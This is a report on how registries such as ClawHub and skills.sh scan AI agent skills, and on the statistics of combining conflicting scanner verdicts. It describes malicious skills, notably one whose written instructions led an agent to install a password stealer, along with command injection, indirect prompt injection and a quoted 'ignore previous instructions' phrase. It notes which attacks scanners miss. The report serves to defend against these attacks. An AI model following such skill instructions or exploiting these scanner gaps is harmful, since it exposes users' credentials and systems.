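# How to read conflicting security scanner verdicts on AI agent skills

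## Agent skills and the tools that scan them

An agent skill is an installable package that tells an AI agent how to do a particular task. The agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call online services. Most people get skills from a registry, a public catalogue such as ClawHub or skills.sh. Since the skills come from third parties, the registries run security scanners that inspect them and report risks. ClawHub and skills.sh both use several scanners per skill, and the results for a single skill often conflict.

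Scanners disagree about the skill *voice-message*, which directs an agent to generate an audio clip and send it through Feishu (Lark outside China), a workplace messaging service. The agent does this by running a script with an access token as a command argument. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four public reports on the skill. The scanner from Snyk, a software security company, reports a high-severity credential risk and blocks the skill. NVIDIA's SkillSpector lists missing user warnings, rates the severity as medium and passes the skill. Socket and Gen's Agent Trust Hub both pass it, and neither report contains a matching credential finding. Snyk's objection has some merit, because other programs on the same machine can often read a command's arguments, and logs may keep them. However, many legitimate scripts also pass tokens this way. A vote count would favor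 installing the skill three to one, but it would leave out the reason Snyk blocked it.

### What a skill contains

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) defines a skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file that teaches an agent a specific task or domain, plus any scripts or reference material it needs. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills*.

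An installed skill does nothing until the agent loads it. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the agent judges from a skill's description whether it would help with the task, and if so loads the full content into its context window, the text the model is working from. The skill's instructions can then direct the agent to read files, run commands, call outside services or send messages. The skill acts with whatever permissions the agent has. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary code libraries, where a developer chooses which functions to call, whereas the agent decides when to use a skill.

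Most skills are nearly all prose. Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA released a snapshot of 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, taken on 31 May 2026. Only about 20% included any file besides SKILL.md, and about 10% included code.

A skill with almost no code can still do harm through its written instructions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one such skill on ClawHub, called "Yahoo Finance", that no antivirus product flagged. The setup instructions in its SKILL.md were for Windows users to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside, and for Mac users to run a script from a text-sharing site, which fetched a second file from a remote server. Sixteen antivirus products recognised the final file in the Mac chain as malware. It was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords,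 browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The detectable malware was outside the package, which held only directions to it. The skill's publisher had at least 314 skills on ClawHub, and VirusTotal's analysis judged all of them malicious.

The number of skills to check has grown fast. According to Gao and colleagues, the skills.sh directory listed over 1.3 million on 18 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic gave a lower total of 1 million published skills, along with nearly 280 million installations and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format. It gave these figures when it donated the standard, its name and its website to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. The proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills. Nobody can review this many submissions by hand, so the registries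 depend on automated tools.

### What each kind of scanner reads

VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that runs a file past many antivirus products, or engines. Koc and colleagues put the number at around seventy, together with services that rate the reputation of web addresses. Engines mostly match files against traits of known malware, so they do well on a bundled trojan but poorly on a skill whose only malicious content is a sentence of instructions. In February 2026 VirusTotal extended a separate tool, Code Insight, to skills. It uses a language model from Google's Gemini family to read the package, beginning with SKILL.md, and summarise what the skill does, covering whether it downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, or pushes the agent towards unsafe behaviour. Code Insight caught the "Yahoo Finance" skill that every engine missed. A result under VirusTotal's name can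 come from either the engines or Code Insight, so it helps to check which.

Static analysis searches text and code for fixed patterns without running anything. ClawHub's static scanner checks for patterns including dangerous shell commands, code that reads credentials, secrets stored in plain text and installation from untrusted sources. These rules take little compute and give the same result every time. They match patterns regardless of purpose, so a security guide that quotes a dangerous command can trigger the same rule as a skill that issues it.

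Hybrid scanners combine pattern matching with a language model. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source tool, checks for 64 patterns in 16 categories and can then use a language model to weigh context and intent and filter out false alarms. Each finding adds 50 points if critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. The tool rates a total of 20 or less "safe", 21 to 50 "caution", and anything higher "do not install". Two high findings therefore total 50 and get "caution", but in a skill with executable scripts they total 65 and get "do not install". The tool's published limitations include text in images, compiled or encrypted files, languages other than English, and anything that happens only when the skill runs.

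Cisco's skill scanner has a similar design, with pattern matching, code analysis and an optional language model. Snyk combines several language-model judges with fixed rules, and looks in particular for prompts that seem harmless but can trigger a harmful action. Socket describes its work on skills as code analysis, covering Python, JavaScript and more than ten other languages.

Even scanners of the same general kind can disagree on an easy case. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote a deliberately malicious skill that is described as a spreadsheet summariser but also prints every environment variable, where programs often keep passwords. In the sample output for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), which runs several scanners together, Cisco's scanner rates this skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector gives it 31 points and advises caution. Settings also matter, because ClawScan runs both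 tools without their language models unless the user supplies access to one.

ClawScan also supplies the last kind of tool, the registry's judge model. This language model receives the skill and the scanners' findings, then issues one label. In the May snapshot, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills. Its inputs included the skill's origin, its metadata and the registry's moderation history, none of which the individual scanners fully covered. The judge also makes errors, some of which it shares with the scanners that rely on language models.

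None of these tools fully observes what an agent does when it follows the skill. They also scan different parts of the package, which may help explain why no two of ClawHub's three scanners shared more than about a tenth of their combined flags.

### From upload to verdict

ClawHub's procedure changed several times during 2026. In February, when OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, the process had these steps:

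1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive in a fixed way and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and reuses any Code Insight result it finds there.
3. If there is none, it uploads the whole archive for a fresh analysis.
4. A "benign" result from Code Insight brings automatic approval. A "suspicious" one adds a warning but leaves the skill available. A "malicious" one blocks downloads at once.
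5. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

At that stage, one language model's verdict determined whether ClawHub approved a skill. OpenClaw warned that a skill with harmful instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature.

By the end of May, VirusTotal, the static scanner and SkillSpector each examined a skill after its publisher uploaded it or linked to its source. ClawScan, the judge model, then weighed their output and issued a public registry verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The registry also produced a "skill card" documenting the package. Koc and colleagues list cryptographic signing as a further step that is proposed but not yet built.

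The set of scanners kept changing after that. In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's documentation, treated VirusTotal as "telemetry" to complement ClawHub's own analysis. In its sample result, 2 of 64 engines classified a skill as malicious, 1 as suspicious and 61 as clean. By September, OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that checks agent instructions for vulnerability patterns. In late November, OpenClaw described an audit page that combined SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis, and VirusTotal was no longer listed. A "clean" verdict from May therefore rests on different evidence than one from November. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub now rejects any skill that contains them before A.I.G runs.

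The user gets a status and a risk level. The status (pass, review, warn or malicious, with pending and error for unfinished audits) is advice on how to respond. The risk level (low, medium or high) mainly describes how much power the skill has when someone uses it as intended. OpenClaw's example is a publishing skill that does what it claims but gets status "review" and risk "medium" because it can act with real authority over an account. For severe findings, ClawHub can also hide a listing or place its publisher under a hold, which OpenClaw can lift after confirming a false positive.

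Vercel is the web-hosting company behind skills.sh. Its announcement, *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, describes three independent reports on each skill's public page, from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Vercel's command-line tool shows the results and risk levels before it installs a skill, and Snyk adds that installing a skill automatically sends it to Snyk's scanner. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard, and warns anyone who visits their pages directly. The announcement gives no rule for how many of the three scanners must flag a skill before the site does this. Users have to weigh the three reports themselves for any skill the site doesn't hide.

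### Measuring a scanner

In this report, a flag is a scanner result of "suspicious", "malicious" or "fail". A flag is evidence to weigh, and the lack of one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Koc and colleagues also count missing results and scanner errors as "not flagged". A registry verdict is the single label that a registry publishes after weighing its scanners' results. An advisory is a warning that a skill has risky powers or poor disclosure, not a claim that its author means harm.

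The usual measures of accuracy come from a table of four counts. Take an invented registry of 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all skills that are malicious, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Precision is low because harmless skills are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the malicious ones. If the base rate were 10%, the same scanner would flag 900 malicious and 450 harmless skills, and its precision would be 67%.

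Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors have 90–100% recall on confirmed malicious skills and a 0% false positive rate on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. Zero false positives in 100 skills is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 39,000 false alarms across 1.3 million skills. The most popular skills are also probably tidier than the rest. Snyk's figures cover only critical findings, so they don't apply to the one on *voice-message*, which was rated high.

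A small test shows how far recall and precision can differ. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector, with its language model off, over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their firm used or was considering. They read all 276 high or critical findings by hand and found no malice in any. Some of the flagged files quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent to disregard it. Yet when they planted ten malicious skills of their own, the scanner blocked nine. Ten home-made samples are weak evidence about real attackers, but the results fit the pattern in the table, where a tool can catch most bad skills while nearly all its alarms on ordinary ones are false.

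Seven of the 276 findings were nonetheless accurate. Three concerned settings that the firm deliberately kept broad, and four concerned older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. Precision is about 2.5% if every accurate finding counts as correct, and zero if only findings of malice count. NVIDIA reports a precision of about 87% for SkillSpector with the language model on, but that figure is not the share of flagged skills that are malicious, because the tool also looks for vulnerabilities.

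### What a flag may mean

Most people assume the meaning is malicious intent. The "Yahoo Finance" skill is a clear case, since its stated purpose was a cover for installing a password stealer.

A flag may instead report a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody else could exploit. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *security-audit* (2026) fails the skill of that name because the skill has the agent run a shell command containing package names copied from the project under audit. An attacker could plant a package name with a second command hidden in it, and the agent would run both. The skill's author may well be honest, but the user is still exposed. Snyk's credential finding on *voice-message* also reports a vulnerability, as does the "suspicious" label on ClawHub's *Skill Publish*, where the review notes a possible command injection but adds that the instructions do not explicitly encourage malicious behaviour.

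A skill can have excessive power without having a flaw. Koc and colleagues cite a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login token. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, while the registry verdict was clean. They consider both results correct because the advisory describes what the user is accepting and the skill doesn't hide it. Scanners also differ on whether power alone is enough to fail a skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *code* (2026) lists command execution, dynamic execution and exposure to indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads), but still passes the skill as safe.

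These cases often depend on whether a skill discloses what it does, and a discrepancy can be hard to interpret. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) records a "suspicious" verdict for a skill that advertised VirusTotal integration and requested an API key, but whose code only ran local pattern checks and exempted itself from them. The discrepancy could be deceit or a sign of an unfinished product, and the judge model recommended asking the skill's author.

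Lastly, a flag may mean that a skill breaks a policy, a rule about what a registry will carry or a scanner will accept. ClawHub rated a browser-automation skill "malicious" that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The person who installs the skill is not necessarily the victim, and Koc and colleagues compare it to the "potentially unwanted applications" that antivirus companies keep separate from malware. Policies can also cover much milder conduct. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *production-ready* (2026) fails a skill partly because it downloads and runs scripts from three makers of security tools, Anchore, Gitleaks and Truffle Security, that were not on the scanner's list of trusted organisations. Running unverified scripts from the internet is risky, but a scanner with a longer list might have passed the same files.

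## What several imperfect verdicts can prove in theory

Scanners flag skills for different reasons, so their verdicts are hard to combine. Combining them is simplest in an ideal case, where every scanner looks only for malice and the user knows each one's recall and false positive rate. This case sets the upper limit on what a set of verdicts could prove, and modest departures from it weaken the proof a great deal.

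### Combining verdicts with Bayes' rule

Take a registry of 10,000 skills with a base rate of 1%, and a scanner with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 80 of the 100 malicious skills and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Before the scan, the odds that any given skill was malicious were 1 to 99. Among the flagged skills they are 80 to 990, or 8 to 99, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. This multiplier is the flag's likelihood ratio. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio too:

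- Flag: recall ÷ false positive rate = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8
- No flag: (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false positive rate) = 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22

Bayes' rule, written for odds, is then a single multiplication:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

Odds of 8 to 99 amount to a probability of 8 in 107, or 7.5%.

If several scanners err independently, the user can multiply the odds that a skill is malicious by each scanner's likelihood ratio in turn. This requires conditional independence, which means that one scanner's verdict does not help predict another's among malicious skills or among harmless ones. Scanners that meet this condition can still agree more often than chance across the whole registry, but only because they all respond to malice.

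Suppose three such scanners examine every skill, and two of them flag it. The combined likelihood ratio is 8 × 8 × 0.22, or about 14.2. The odds become 14.2 to 99, a probability of 13%. The expected numbers for the whole registry are:

| Flags out of three | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Probability of malice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.8 | 7,217.1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 2,405.7 | 0.4% |
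| 2 | 38.4 | 267.3 | 13% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 9.9 | 84% |

If only one of the three scanners flags the skill, it is less likely to be malicious than it was before any scan (0.4% against 1%), because the two clean results together are stronger evidence than the one flag. Even if two of the three flag it, the skill is probably harmless.

A low base rate would have the same effect on a real antivirus engine. Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, studied 9.4 million files from VirusTotal and estimated that more than half were malicious. They estimated that Kaspersky's engine had a recall of 96%, a false positive rate of 19% and a precision of 87%. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 5%.

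### Threshold rules

A threshold rule calls an item malicious when at least *t* of *n* scanners flag it. If the scanners are independent and each has recall *r*, the recall of the rule is the sum, over every *k* from *t* to *n*, of

C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* scanners out of *n*. Replacing *r* with the false positive rate gives the false positive rate of the rule. For the three scanners above, the choice of threshold has these effects:

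| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 27.1% | 4% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 24% |
| All 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | 84% |

The right choice depends on what happens to a flagged skill. A 27% false positive rate may be tolerable if a flag only sends the skill to closer automated review, but not if the flag takes the skill offline.

Du and colleagues worked out how a majority vote performs as the number of engines grows. If 20 or more independent engines each catch over 80% of malware, the majority catches nearly all of it. If each engine catches 70%, it takes about 50 engines. Du and colleagues call majority voting "useless" when each engine catches half of the malware or less, however many engines vote.

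That last result applies to the majority threshold, and lower thresholds can still work well. Suppose 50 independent scanners each have a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, a malicious skill gets 20 flags and a harmless one gets 0.5. A majority rule would miss about nine in ten malicious skills. A threshold of five flags would catch nearly all of them and flag about one or two harmless skills in 10,000.

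Counting flags also assumes that every scanner deserves the same weight. Suppose scanner A has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, while scanner B has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 45%. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 50 if it comes from A and 2 if it comes from B. If only A flags a skill, the combined ratio is about 9, and the probability of malice rises from 1% to 8%. If only B flags it, the combined ratio is about 1, and the probability stays at about 1%. Counting flags would treat both cases as the same one-to-one tie. To weigh Snyk's block on *voice-message* against the three passes, a user would need these ratios for all four scanners.

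### When scanners share their errors

The calculation changes if the three scanners are copies of one another. Each still has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so testing any one of them alone would give the same result as before. But the second and third flags follow automatically from the first, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Three flags therefore multiply the odds by 8 instead of 512, and the probability of malice is 7.5% instead of 84%. The absence of flags is also weaker evidence. It leaves a 0.22% probability of malice, about twenty times as high as with three independent scanners.

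Real scanners are seldom exact copies, but even a little copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the three scanners share a common verdict on a random tenth of skills and judge the other nine tenths independently. The probability that a skill with three flags is malicious then drops to 33%. The drop is steep because three independent scanners would all raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless skills. The shared verdicts raise that to 1.1%, while the share of malicious skills that get three flags barely changes.

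Antivirus research often ignores correlation between engines. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021) point out in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* that threshold rules and majority votes both treat engines as independent voters, although some groups of engines give highly correlated verdicts. Skill scanners' verdicts may also be correlated. Two scanners may search for the same dangerous phrases or send the skill's text to similar language models. A registry's judge model reads the other scanners' findings before it decides, so its verdict is not an independent vote.

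### Scanners that specialise

Scanners can also depart from the ideal case by looking for different attacks. Suppose half of all malicious skills attack through code and half through prose. A code scanner catches 80% of the code attacks and 10% of the prose attacks, and a prose scanner does the reverse. Each flags 10% of harmless skills. Their errors are independent within each kind of attack and among harmless skills.

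If the registry requires both flags, it catches 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of each kind of attack, and therefore 8% of all malicious skills. It also flags 1% of harmless ones. If it accepts either flag, a malicious skill escapes only when both scanners miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. This rule catches 82% of malicious skills but also flags 19% of harmless ones. Neither rule is attractive, because the strict one misses about nine tenths of the malicious skills that at least one scanner flags, and the loose one combines both scanners' false alarms.

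Published accuracy figures would not show this. Each scanner has an overall recall of 45%, so a user who assumed the two were independent would expect 20% of malicious skills to be flagged by both. At a base rate of 1%, that user would put the probability of malice after two flags at 17%. The true probability is 7.5%, compared with 4% after one flag alone. The second flag adds little because each scanner mostly misses the attacks that the other is good at catching.

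The user can do better by considering which scanner is relevant to the package. Most skills on ClawHub contain only a SKILL.md file, so any attack in them has to work through prose. The code scanner in this example flags malicious and harmless skills of this kind at the same 10% rate, so its likelihood ratio is 1 whether it flags the skill or not. The prose scanner's flag keeps its full ratio of 8, and the code scanner's pass should not count against it. "Yahoo Finance" was a real case of this kind. Code Insight's warning deserved nearly all the weight, even though the antivirus engines flagged nothing.

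Voting assumes that the scanners all test for the same thing. Scanners that look for different attacks test for different kinds of malice, and those that look for vulnerabilities or excessive power may not be testing for malice at all. If one scanner passes a skill and another flags it, both can then be correct, with no disagreement for a vote to settle.

### What overlap statistics can show

Studies of scanners usually summarise disagreement with one of two numbers. Jaccard overlap compares the items that two scanners both flag with the items that at least one of them flags:

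Jaccard overlap = items flagged by both ÷ items flagged by either

Cohen's kappa also counts the items that neither scanner flags, and then corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which two scanners give the same verdict. Chance agreement is the share on which they would match if each kept its flagging rate but flagged items at random. If the rates are *a* and *b*, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

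The correction matters because most skills are harmless. Two scanners that each flag a random 2% of skills will agree on 96% of them, nearly always because neither flags the skill, but their kappa will be 0. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas use uncorrected agreement for antivirus engines, and leave out files that either engine failed to scan instead of counting them as "not flagged". The average over all pairs of engines is called synchronicity.

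Both Jaccard overlap and kappa have a low maximum when one scanner flags far more skills than the other. Suppose scanner A flags 2,000 of 10,000 skills and scanner B flags 200. Their agreement is highest if A also flags all 200 of B's skills. Even then, the Jaccard overlap is only 200 ÷ 2,000, or 0.10. The verdicts match on those 200 skills and on the 8,000 that neither flags, so observed agreement is 82%. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.98, or 78.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.788) ÷ (1 − 0.788), or about 0.15.

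For any two flagging rates, with *a* the larger, the ceilings are:

- Jaccard overlap: b ÷ a
- Kappa: 2b(1 − a) ÷ (a + b − 2ab)

A Jaccard overlap of 0.08 would be close to the maximum for this pair, although it looks like near-total disagreement. Random flagging would give about 0.02. Reporting the share of B's flags that A also raises helps, because that share can reach 100%.

Equal flagging rates remove the ceiling on overlap, but overlap can still be low for reasons unrelated to the scanners' quality. Two of the independent scanners from the first example each have 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 skills, they flag 163 of the same skills and 1,977 between them. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.08 and their kappa is 0.05. Both look for the same thing and find most of it, but malicious skills are so rare that most flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom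 fall on the same skill. At a base rate of 50%, the same two scanners would have an overlap of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.49.

So low overlap alone does not prove that scanners look for different risks, or that one of them is bad. The overlap among ClawHub's scanners, at most about a tenth, is within the range this example produces. An overlap from a collection full of malware also cannot be compared directly with one from a public registry. High overlap does not prove accuracy either, since two copies of a poor scanner have a Jaccard overlap and a kappa of 1.

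### Estimating accuracy without known answers

All of these calculations need each scanner's recall and false positive rate. Measuring those directly requires a set of skills whose true status is known, but statisticians can also estimate them without one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model assumes that every item has a hidden true class, and that each observer has a fixed probability of reporting each class given the item's true class. For skills, with only two classes, these probabilities reduce to a recall and a false positive rate for each scanner.

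The estimation uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates:

1. Start with a provisional probability of malice for each skill, for example the share of scanners that flag it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate the base rate and each scanner's recall and false positive rate from them. A skill with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a malicious skill and 0.3 of a harmless one.
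3. Use the new rates to recalculate every skill's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". It can work because, under conditional independence, only the true status of the skills makes scanners' flags coincide more often than chance. The method estimates high accuracy for a scanner whose flags tend to match those of several others, and low accuracy for one that flags skills at random.

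Fitting the model requires at least three scanners. Three scanners can flag a skill in eight possible patterns, and since the shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, they provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the base rate, three recalls and three false positive rates. Two scanners would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. ClawHub in May and skills.sh each had three scanners, which is just enough to fit the model but leaves no extra numbers to test it.

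Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, applied a model of this type to antivirus verdicts on 279,327 programs that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. *Maat* (2020), a later study of how to label malware from VirusTotal reports, explains the weighting by the idea that engines with more consistent verdicts are more likely to match the hidden truth. The 2015 model predicted labels derived at a later date more accurately than every unweighted threshold rule. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test whether the better labels would produce a better malware detector.

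The weighting relies on strong assumptions. Du and colleagues list four:

- Each engine has the same false positive rate on every harmless file and the same recall on every malicious one.
- The engines err independently.
- About half of the files are malicious.
- The engines have low false positive rates and also miss a lot of malware.

The last two come from the starting beliefs that Kantchelian and colleagues built into their 2015 Bayesian model. Du and colleagues tested what happens when the data violate them, using simulated files of which 20% were malicious. When the engines had error rates between 10% and 20%, both the 2015 model and their own method estimated the quantities to within about 0.01. When the error rates were between 40% and 50%, the 2015 model became erratic. With 35 engines, its estimate of the base rate was too high by about 0.8, so it classified nearly every file as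 malware. A registry with a base rate near 1% is also far from the even mix of malicious and benign files that the 2015 model assumes.

Du and colleagues' method drops the last two assumptions but keeps the first two. It treats the majority verdict as provisionally true, measures each engine against it, and then corrects for the errors the majority itself would make. They also tried to relax the first assumption by shifting each engine's error rates up or down by as much as 20 percentage points from file to file, and found little change. But they drew each shift separately for every file and engine, so the shifts average out. Specialised scanners differ because their recall rises or falls with the kind of attack.

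### How correlated errors break the estimates

Copying distorts the results of Dawid and Skene's model more than those of a simple vote. In the earlier example, three scanners each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If A and B are copies and C is independent, the model can account for A and B never differing only by treating their shared verdict as the truth. It therefore gives both of them a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, and puts the base rate at 10.7%, the share of skills that they flag. Measured against this false truth, C's estimated recall is 15%, although it really catches 80% of malicious skills. The model fits the data perfectly, so the user can't detect the error from the output.

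Du and colleagues removed one TrendMicro product and one McAfee product from their data because another from the same company was already there. They then used the estimated error rates to simulate votes among the remaining 47 engines, and the majority was right essentially every time. The simulation drew each engine's errors independently, so this result depends on the assumption that real engines' errors are independent. The estimates also changed depending on which engines were included. Kaspersky's estimated false positive rate was about 6% in a group of four popular engines and 19% in the full group.

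Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a reliable reference test. Tests that use the same biological principle do not err independently, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Modelling that dependence adds unknowns, and the data may then be insufficient for a unique answer. With three scanners, even one extra unknown is too many, because the model that assumes independence already uses all seven available numbers.

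More tests leave more room to model dependencies, but the analyst still has to decide which ones to include. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often cannot tell whether two tests are dependent, or whether the dependence affects all patients or only some. One common check compares the observed rate of agreement between each pair of tests with the rate the fitted model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined such checks on simulated data with four tests, two of them dependent among diseased patients. When a model of three tests fits the data exactly, the observed and predicted rates are the same, so the check has nothing to detect, as the example with A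 and B shows.

Knowledge from outside the data can help. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) adapts Dawid and Skene's model to a related task, naming the family that a malicious file belongs to. It keeps a list of antivirus products linked by a common owner, a licensed engine or a sharing agreement, and counts matching answers from linked products as one vote. On two collections whose family names came from sources other than antivirus products, the model was right 64% and 57% of the time, compared with 60% and 51% for a vote in which the most common name wins. But some correlations have no known cause, and a list of business relationships will miss them.

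Translating the products' answers into a common vocabulary improved accuracy more than statistical weighting did. With the same voting rule, ClarAVy was on average 6.5 percentage points more accurate than AVClass, the leading earlier tool. Joyce and colleagues attribute this to better reading of the labels and better matching of different names for the same family. The statistical weighting added 4.9 points. For 19% of the files in the first collection, no product gave the right family name, so no way of combining their answers could have recovered it.

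If the correct answers are known for even a small sample, a model can learn how much weight to give each engine. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a model of this kind, a logistic regression. It does not need the engines to be independent, because two identical engines share the weight that one would have had. With only 100 randomly chosen labelled programs, it caught 80% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best threshold rule caught 60% at the same rate. In the registry of 10,000 skills, that would mean finding 80 malicious skills instead of 60, with about ten false alarms either way.

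A skill registry would need to label far more than 100 randomly chosen skills to do the same. If 1% of skills are malicious, a random sample of 100 contains one malicious skill on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Reviewers could find malicious examples faster by checking flagged skills, but that sample would leave out the attacks that every scanner misses.

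## Antivirus engines compared on the same files

For each engine, VirusTotal reports whether the engine flags a file and, if it does, a short label such as "Trojan:AndroidOS/GingerMaster.A". Engines can disagree about whether a file is malicious, or agree that it is but label it differently. Studies that compare many engines on the same files often mix these two kinds of disagreement, even though their causes are partly different. Selecting only files that the engines agree are malicious does not make their labels agree.

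### Recall on malware identified by hand

*AV-Meter* (Mohaisen and Alrawi, 2014) used more than 12,000 malware samples that analysts had identified by hand. The samples came from 11 families, which are groups of malicious programs derived from the same source code. They included Zeus, which steals banking credentials, several programs that flood websites with traffic, and tools for spying on particular organisations. In May 2013, Mohaisen and Alrawi retrieved the latest VirusTotal results for these samples from 48 engines.

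Average recall across engines and families was 59%, and the best result for any engine on any family was 99.7%. In nine of the 11 families, more than half of the engines flagged most of the samples, so a majority vote would have caught most of them. The engines were not all weak on the same families, and engines in a small group could catch samples that others in the group missed. Three engines together caught every sample of a family called JKDDoS, and ten caught every Zeus sample. But Mohaisen and Alrawi chose these groups after seeing the results, adding at each step the engine that caught the most remaining samples. The collection also had no harmless files, so an engine that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure how often a single engine's flag is wrong.

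For Zeus, the average Jaccard overlap between two engines was about 0.5. If two engines flag equally many samples, this overlap means that each has a two-thirds chance of flagging a sample the other has flagged, not the 50% chance that Mohaisen and Alrawi describe. Two independent engines that each catch two thirds of the malware would also have an overlap of 0.5, so the figure does not show that the engines look for different things.

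Agreement between engines also doesn't show that they are independent. On the Zeus malware family, 24 engines matched one leading engine almost perfectly. In other families where this pattern appeared, a different engine led. Mohaisen and Alrawi suggest that the companies may share results, scan the same set of samples, or copy the leading engine's list of known files. Some of the matching could also occur without any of these, since two engines that each catch 98% of the samples will nearly always agree.

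### Android apps without known answers

Hand-checked collections are small. Hurier, Allix and colleagues, in *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions* (2016), instead took about 2.1 million Android apps, 70% of them from Google Play, and collected the verdicts of 66 engines. Nobody knew which apps were malicious, so they compared three ways that researchers decide:

- **Any engine:** at least one of the 66 engines flags the app. This gave 689,209 apps, a third of those with reports.
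- **Two of ten:** at least two of ten popular engines flag the app, and no label contains the word "adware". This gave 44,615 apps, about 6% of the number above.
- **Hand-verified:** the app belongs to Genome, a collection of 1,248 malicious apps that other researchers had compiled manually.

Hurier and colleagues proposed four measures of how far the engines' verdicts agree, each running from 0 to 1:

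| Measure | Meaning | Any engine | Two of ten | Hand-verified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equiponderance | Twice the smallest share of engines that accounts for half of all flags | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exclusivity | Share of apps that only one engine flags | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Average share of engines that flag an app | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Synchronicity | Average agreement between pairs of engines | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

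Synchronicity here is the number of apps that both engines in a pair flag, divided by the number that the less active engine flags. Unlike Jaccard overlap, it can still be high when one engine flags far more apps than the other. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas use the same name for a different measure.

Under the "any engine" rule, an average of six engines flagged each app. Nine engines raised as many flags as the other 57 combined. The most active engine flagged 367,435 apps, while at least one flagged none. Only 12% of engine pairs had an agreement above 0.8. In *Machine-Learning based analysis and classification of Android Malware Signatures*, Martín, Hernández and de los Santos (2019) studied more than 80,000 apps with at least one flag and likewise found that often only a few engines flagged an app.

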